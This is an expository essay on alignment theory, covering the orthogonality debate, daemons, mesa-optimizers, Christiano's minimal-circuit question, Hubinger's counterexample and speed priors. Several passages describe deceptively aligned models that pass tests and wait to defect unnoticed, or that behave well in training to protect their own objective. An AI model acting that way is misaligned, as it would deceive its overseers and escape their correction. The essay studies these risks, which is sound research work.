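By 2024, Taylor had left MIRI and rejected the strong orthogonality thesis. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, published that year, she also rejects an opposite view inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, the "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same ones. She denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

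One of Taylor's arguments is about daemons. She links to her second post on the subject, written some years before, which she calls "a very strange post", and to Christiano's comment on it. Suppose developers build an AI with one part for beliefs and another for goals, and then give it far more computing power. If the part for beliefs searches through a huge number of programs, it may find one that is a better agent than the whole system, and that program may take over. Taylor lists several proposals in which researchers found problems of this general kind. One is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs might contain intelligent aliens who use their predictions to gain influence. Another is the logical inductor, where a trader might manipulate the prices to bring a copy of itself into the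 real world.

These cases are thought experiments, since nobody can run such systems at the necessary scale, and they count only against the designs in question. Taylor therefore concludes only that a workable division between beliefs and values, if one exists, will probably look quite different from the naive one and be hard to find. In 2017, she had treated daemons as a drawback that an agent could accept to keep its goal, but here she treats them as evidence that developers may not know how to give an agent a separate goal in the first place.

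A commenter replied that at least the weak orthogonality thesis survives. The commenter was confident that someone could design an anti-daemon immune system, and argued that an agent would build itself in a way that let daemons take over only knowingly, and only if it expected them to pursue something close to its own values, so values would not shift much. Taylor had guessed, very roughly, that the relation between intelligence and values was only 3 degrees away from diagonal, while the commenter suspected it was more like 60.

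This reply is convincing if the immune system uses few resources. If it uses many, an agent in a race may have to choose between defending itself and keeping up with a faster rival, and it might reasonably prefer to let in daemons that share only some of its values. Its values would then shift, even though it made the choice with full knowledge. The reply also assumes that the agent understands the danger before it has any daemons that could influence its design. Taylor did accept that the question was open to evidence, and told another commenter that a theory of agents with separate values that daemons could not overcome would count against her view.

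The post *orthogonality is expensive* summarizes a different argument about efficiency, from a writer called Beren. An AI with separate parts for its model of the world, its goals and its planning can in principle take on a new goal without relearning everything else. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, have no such division. They learn directly which actions lead to reward, so they have less to compute when they act, but what they have learned may work badly if the reward changes. Developers often prefer them because they are much more efficient. This suggests that being able to change goals takes extra computation, but it doesn't show that any particular goal does. One such system trained to make paperclips could be as efficient as another trained to make staples.

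### Keeping a goal fixed

The blogger lumpenspace made a stronger claim about particular goals in April 2026, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that it would be at a disadvantage against competitors. As it learned more physics, it would have to keep translating its new picture of the world back into the human-scale idea of a paperclip. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither, and might therefore win.

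The essay doesn't estimate the overhead, and much depends on how it grows. If an agent can work out once what a paperclip is in terms of its new physics and then reuse the answer, the overhead takes a shrinking share of its resources as the agent grows. If every subagent has to do its own translation and check the result, the overhead is more like that of Taylor's fractal immune system. The rival may not avoid this second kind of overhead either, because an agent that values intelligence also needs subagents, and these could come to value something else.

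One critic argued that the orthogonality theses, including the strong one, are about what somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, so the fact that competition favours some goals doesn't count against them. This seems right about the theses as Arbital states them, but developers who expect competition would still want to know how much a goal would handicap an agent. Another critic pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition also works against agents that are cleverer than they need to be. The winners might be fairly simple machines that spread through space and consume whatever energy they find. One reply was that intelligence also brings in resources, as humans demonstrate. Taylor added that the most successful groups would probably combine several levels of intelligence. None of this establishes that intelligence itself is the goal that handicaps an agent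 least.

The essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection to its argument. An agent with a simple goal might gain control of everything before competition could weaken it, and with no rivals left, it could survive despite being inefficient. The essay answers that such an agent would still have to repair itself, look out for new threats and police its own descendants. In the discussion that followed, Taylor described how this could go wrong inside a single mind. One component scores possible futures by a simple rule and never gets cleverer, but the other components do. They develop drives of their own and find ways around the scoring component, until they influence the agent's behaviour more than its official goal does.

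## Whether efficiency itself removes daemons

Daemons use extra computation because they have to work out whether cooperating serves their own goals. A component that simply does its job can skip this step, so a system under enough pressure to save computation might have no daemons at all. Taylor assumed instead that an efficient agent would have to tolerate some daemons, because getting rid of all of them would take too much computation.

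*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) turned this idea into a problem about circuits. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions and relies on it for future ones. The search may find a daemon that predicts well only because it has realized that bad predictors don't survive. When conditions change, it may make "predictions" that serve its own goals. Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for Solomonoff induction, where the search has too much computing power, but he suspected that the fastest way to solve any given problem doesn't involve daemons.

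### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into a new one. The minimal circuit for a problem is the one that solves it with the fewest gates, and Christiano asked whether it could be a daemon. A daemon whose goal is to survive has to use some of its gates to work out that it should predict well. A circuit with that conclusion already wired in would make the same predictions with fewer gates, and could never reach a different conclusion. So the daemon would not be the minimal circuit.

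Christiano also gave another intuition for this, which is that a smaller circuit inside the daemon does the predicting, and one could keep that circuit and discard the rest. He credits Taylor with exploring this intuition, probably in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, where she argued that an agent should in principle be able to learn whatever its subagents know. Taylor's agent needs some method of extracting that knowledge, whereas the minimal circuit is by definition at least as small as anything that any method could extract. Christiano therefore called his question an easy version of the problem.

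His question also involves a different kind of efficiency from Taylor's. Her maximally efficient agent uses resources on searching for programs as well as on running them, but the size of a minimal circuit doesn't include the work of finding it. There are more than 10^200 ways to connect 100 two-input gates to one another and to 100 inputs, so a real agent would usually settle for a larger circuit it could find. A proof that minimal circuits contain no daemons would therefore not refute Taylor's claim that efficient agents have some.

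Such a proof would be hard to find. The parts of a computation can be badly tangled, and in an extreme case the daemon may be cryptographically obfuscated, so that it still runs but nobody can feasibly work out how it works. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem, which rules out the most obvious kind of proof. A commenter replied that the proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, however long it would take to find. This is correct, but such a proof would not help developers who have an obfuscated daemon and want the smaller circuit.

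It is also unclear what would count as a daemon. Commenters pointed out that some problems have an agent built into them. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to simulate the opponent, and a circuit that can simulate any short computer program will simulate a hostile agent if someone gives it a short program for one. Christiano agreed that the question had to exclude such problems.

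Another commenter considered defining a daemon as more optimization than a problem requires, and found a counterexample. Suppose the problem is to predict, to some level of accuracy, an agent whose behaviour includes random noise. The smallest circuit that does this won't memorize the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does. It would therefore contain a daemon under the proposed definition. Christiano expected to find better definitions while working on the proof rather than before starting it.

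### Upstream and downstream daemons

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai described a kind of daemon that saves computation. Early humans lacked the computing power to work out a good policy from the goal of spreading their genes, so evolution gave them useful subgoals, such as eating tasty food and making friends. Dai suggested that a minimal circuit for the same task would also pursue such subgoals directly. It would be a daemon because it would keep pursuing them in a new environment even if they no longer helped.

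Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. Suppose training selects for some result X. An upstream daemon wants something that leads to X in the training environment, as eating well once led to more surviving children. A downstream daemon wants something that X leads to, such as its own survival, and produces X as a means to it. Christiano's argument about skipping a step only works against downstream daemons. An upstream daemon doesn't reason about whether to produce X, so there is no such step to skip.

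He thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but much easier to deal with. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations and look for cases where its goal diverges from theirs. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass these tests and wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

Dai observed that MIRI seemed more worried about upstream daemons, the only kind discussed in Yudkowsky's Arbital article. Christiano replied that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. Without that change, he found it hard to see why wider testing would be so unpromising. As another reason for pessimism, Dai said that developers may not learn from a failed test how to fix the system, and that less careful projects may overtake them while they work it out.

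### From subagents to mesa-optimizers

Taylor's posts are about an agent that guards its own parts. MIRI's later work on embedded agents, which are part of the world they act in, kept much of this view. Such an agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) moved the problem to machine learning, where the process that produces an optimizer is usually not an agent.

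They call this process the base optimizer. It is typically gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score on a base objective. The resulting model is also an optimizer if it searches through options, such as plans, for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search through options. A learned model that is an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and making the two match is the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

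Hubinger and colleagues want these terms to replace "optimization daemons", which they think could mislead because it makes the optimizer sound human. They also warn that a mesa-optimizer is not a subagent. In deep learning, it is a neural network that does some kind of search.

Gradient descent has no goal of its own to protect and can't decide to use 10% of its resources on security, so developers have to build any defences into the training process or inspect the model themselves. Taylor's argument could still apply inside a trained model that sets up subagents, but then the model would be protecting its own objective, which may already be the wrong one.

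The paper comes closest to Taylor's tree of goals when it discusses Eric Drexler's model of AI development, in which AI services develop further services until one of them performs the final task. Any service below the top could be a mesa-optimizer. The paper cites Yudkowsky's Arbital article and Christiano's question about minimal circuits, but nothing by Taylor.

Christiano's two kinds of daemon have close counterparts in the paper. In "side-effect alignment", pursuing the mesa-objective also produces good results on the base objective. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean them, but it would scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. In "instrumental alignment", the model pursues the base objective as a means to its own. A robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean floors until it finds a potted plant, whose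 soil it can vacuum instead. That robot hides nothing, but a more capable model might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it understands it is in training and behaves well in order to keep its own objective.

A toy model in the paper suggests when training will produce mesa-optimizers. Suppose that an environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of possible behaviours. A model that can do *x* bits of search for itself takes *f*(*x*) of those bits to produce. Training has to divide the rest among all the situations, whereas the model can use its whole search on the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets this many bits of optimization:

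(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x* squared (illustrative choices, not the paper's). With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, and the model's own search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits per situation. With 100 situations it supplies 50 of 125 bits, and with 200 it supplies all 100. More varied environments therefore favour models that search.

A penalty on running time should push the other way, because it favours work that training has done in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore offered a "speculative conjecture", citing Christiano, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. But they added that if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue convenient proxies, for the reason Dai had given. A child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid stubbing a toe without working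 out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to.

### Hubinger's counterexample

In September 2019, three months after the paper, Evan Hubinger argued that minimal circuits could be deceptive after all. The hope had been that a deceptive model would need extra time to check whether training was over, so that a strong enough preference for speed would rule it out. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, answered with a construction:

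1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". Suppose that the smallest circuit with a certain average performance on them works by searching for a model and then running it.
2. Suppose that for one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. Each attempt begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and never moves to another.
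4. Average performance on the combined task is the same as average performance on the set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest one that does well enough, and it runs the deceptive model whenever the bad task comes up.

Step 2 is possible because the fastest search finds a model that is easy to reach, which is likely to be simple but not necessarily the fastest. Hubinger thought that for a complex enough task, the simplest successful program would probably be a powerful optimizer with a simple objective. Most simple objectives are not aligned, and many such optimizers would have a reason to behave well during training.

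One commenter noted that the proof uses neither search nor anything specific to deception, and would work for any property that a circuit might have on one task in a set. It shows that the questions about sets of tasks and single tasks are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the result could be made more general, but said that search gave a plausible explanation of why the assumptions should hold. So the case for deceptive minimal circuits depends on steps 1 and 2.

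Another commenter doubted step 1. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a program that does so directly, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. The argument for removing a daemon's deliberation should also apply to the search, leaving only its result. A circuit could identify its task and then run the best policy for it, which would already be wired in. In the extreme, it could look up every answer in a giant table.

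Hubinger replied that minimal circuits have to be small as well as fast. Every entry in a table takes up gates, even when the input doesn't use it, while a learning algorithm can use the same gates for every task. For example, if a wired-in policy takes 1,000 gates per task and a learning algorithm takes a million in total, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. Hubinger also gave the example of a circuit that has to find the lowest point of any convex, or bowl-shaped, function, where it seems hard to do better than gradient descent if there are enough different functions. The commenter accepted that a table would lose if there were infinitely many inputs, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat learning.

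Hubinger's reply is convincing about tables but less convincing about heuristics, which a circuit can also reuse from task to task. The convex example also gives little support to step 2, because gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function finds a point, which can't be deceptive. The construction produces a dangerous circuit only if the most efficient method is a search among programs capable enough to have goals.

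Christiano nevertheless accepted the construction in 2021 as "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether selecting for small circuits could itself cause deception, or whether the cause was always something else. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive model comes from the search inside the circuit, and that search does not select for small circuits.

### Making a safe search produce safe searches

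Hubinger describes the circuit as "sort of trying to do the right thing", because it looks for a policy that solves the problem. But the selection process rewards the circuit for being small, not for looking for small circuits. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A training process would solve this problem if its models used the same process whenever they searched for models.

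*Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* describes a similar regress, in which daemons face daemons of their own. Taylor's regress only has to end at some level, whereas forwarding has to succeed at every level, since a deceptive model at any level can spoil the result. A daemon in control of an agent also has a reason to adopt good defences, while a circuit that runs an internal search has one only if its training provides it.

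Christiano's 2021 comment proposed a way to give a model an incentive to search safely. Suppose a safe way of searching exists and works as well as the unsafe ways. Developers use it to find a model, which then must make a long-range forecast that people can't check directly. The model could run an unsafe search for a forecasting program and report that program's answer, or it could run a safe search for a program that does equally well on the available data. If the people judging the forecast understand why safe searches are better, they will trust the second program more wherever the two disagree. Training on their judgements would then reward the model for searching safely.

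Christiano compared this to any other case where a model's own work creates an alignment risk and the model has to take the precautions its developers would take. The proposal needs a safe search that is already competitive, and judges who can tell which kind of search the model used. Christiano said it was "totally unclear" whether the approach could work recursively, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage people from penalizing computation.

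### Penalizing computation during training

Developers could train models in a way that favours those that use less computation, a preference researchers call a speed prior. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) gives the usual argument for a speed prior, that deceptive programs have to use computation to plan their deception. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* limits the hope of avoiding deception this way to tasks that don't require it, which excludes some of the difficult cases that involve predicting an opponent.

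Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) gives several reasons to doubt that efficiency removes daemons. One is that a deceptive model may have to work out only once that it should do what its training rewards, and can then store the conclusion. If the reasoning takes a million steps and the model uses the result a million times, deception adds an average of one step per use, plus the time to look up the answer. A penalty on computation would work only if this small difference stood out among all the other things that make one model faster than another.

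Strong penalties on running time can also make models perform worse. In one of Hubinger's examples, a model learns to predict how balls bounce around inside a box. If the balls in the training data collide only with close neighbours, the fastest model checks only for those collisions, and its predictions fail once the balls start to mix. A simpler but slower model would check every pair and keep working. More varied training data could prevent this particular failure, but a strong enough penalty leads to a lookup table, which can't handle inputs it doesn't contain. Developers therefore have to combine the preference for speed with one for simplicity, and they don't know what balance would prevent deception. Counting gates sets a balance automatically, but Hubinger saw no clear reason why it would be the right one.

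Hubinger also cites experiments on "double descent". As a neural network gets larger, its performance on new data improves, then worsens, then improves again. Performance is especially bad when the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, then choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one of that size. A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width and not its depth, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger responded that developers could penalize depth instead, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well.

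These experiments measure only performance, so they help estimate how much of it a speed penalty would sacrifice, but not whether the penalty would prevent deception. Hubinger thought a stronger preference for speed would probably make models safer overall, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would also make them less competitive. He was unsure whether this was the best way for developers to trade competitiveness for safety.
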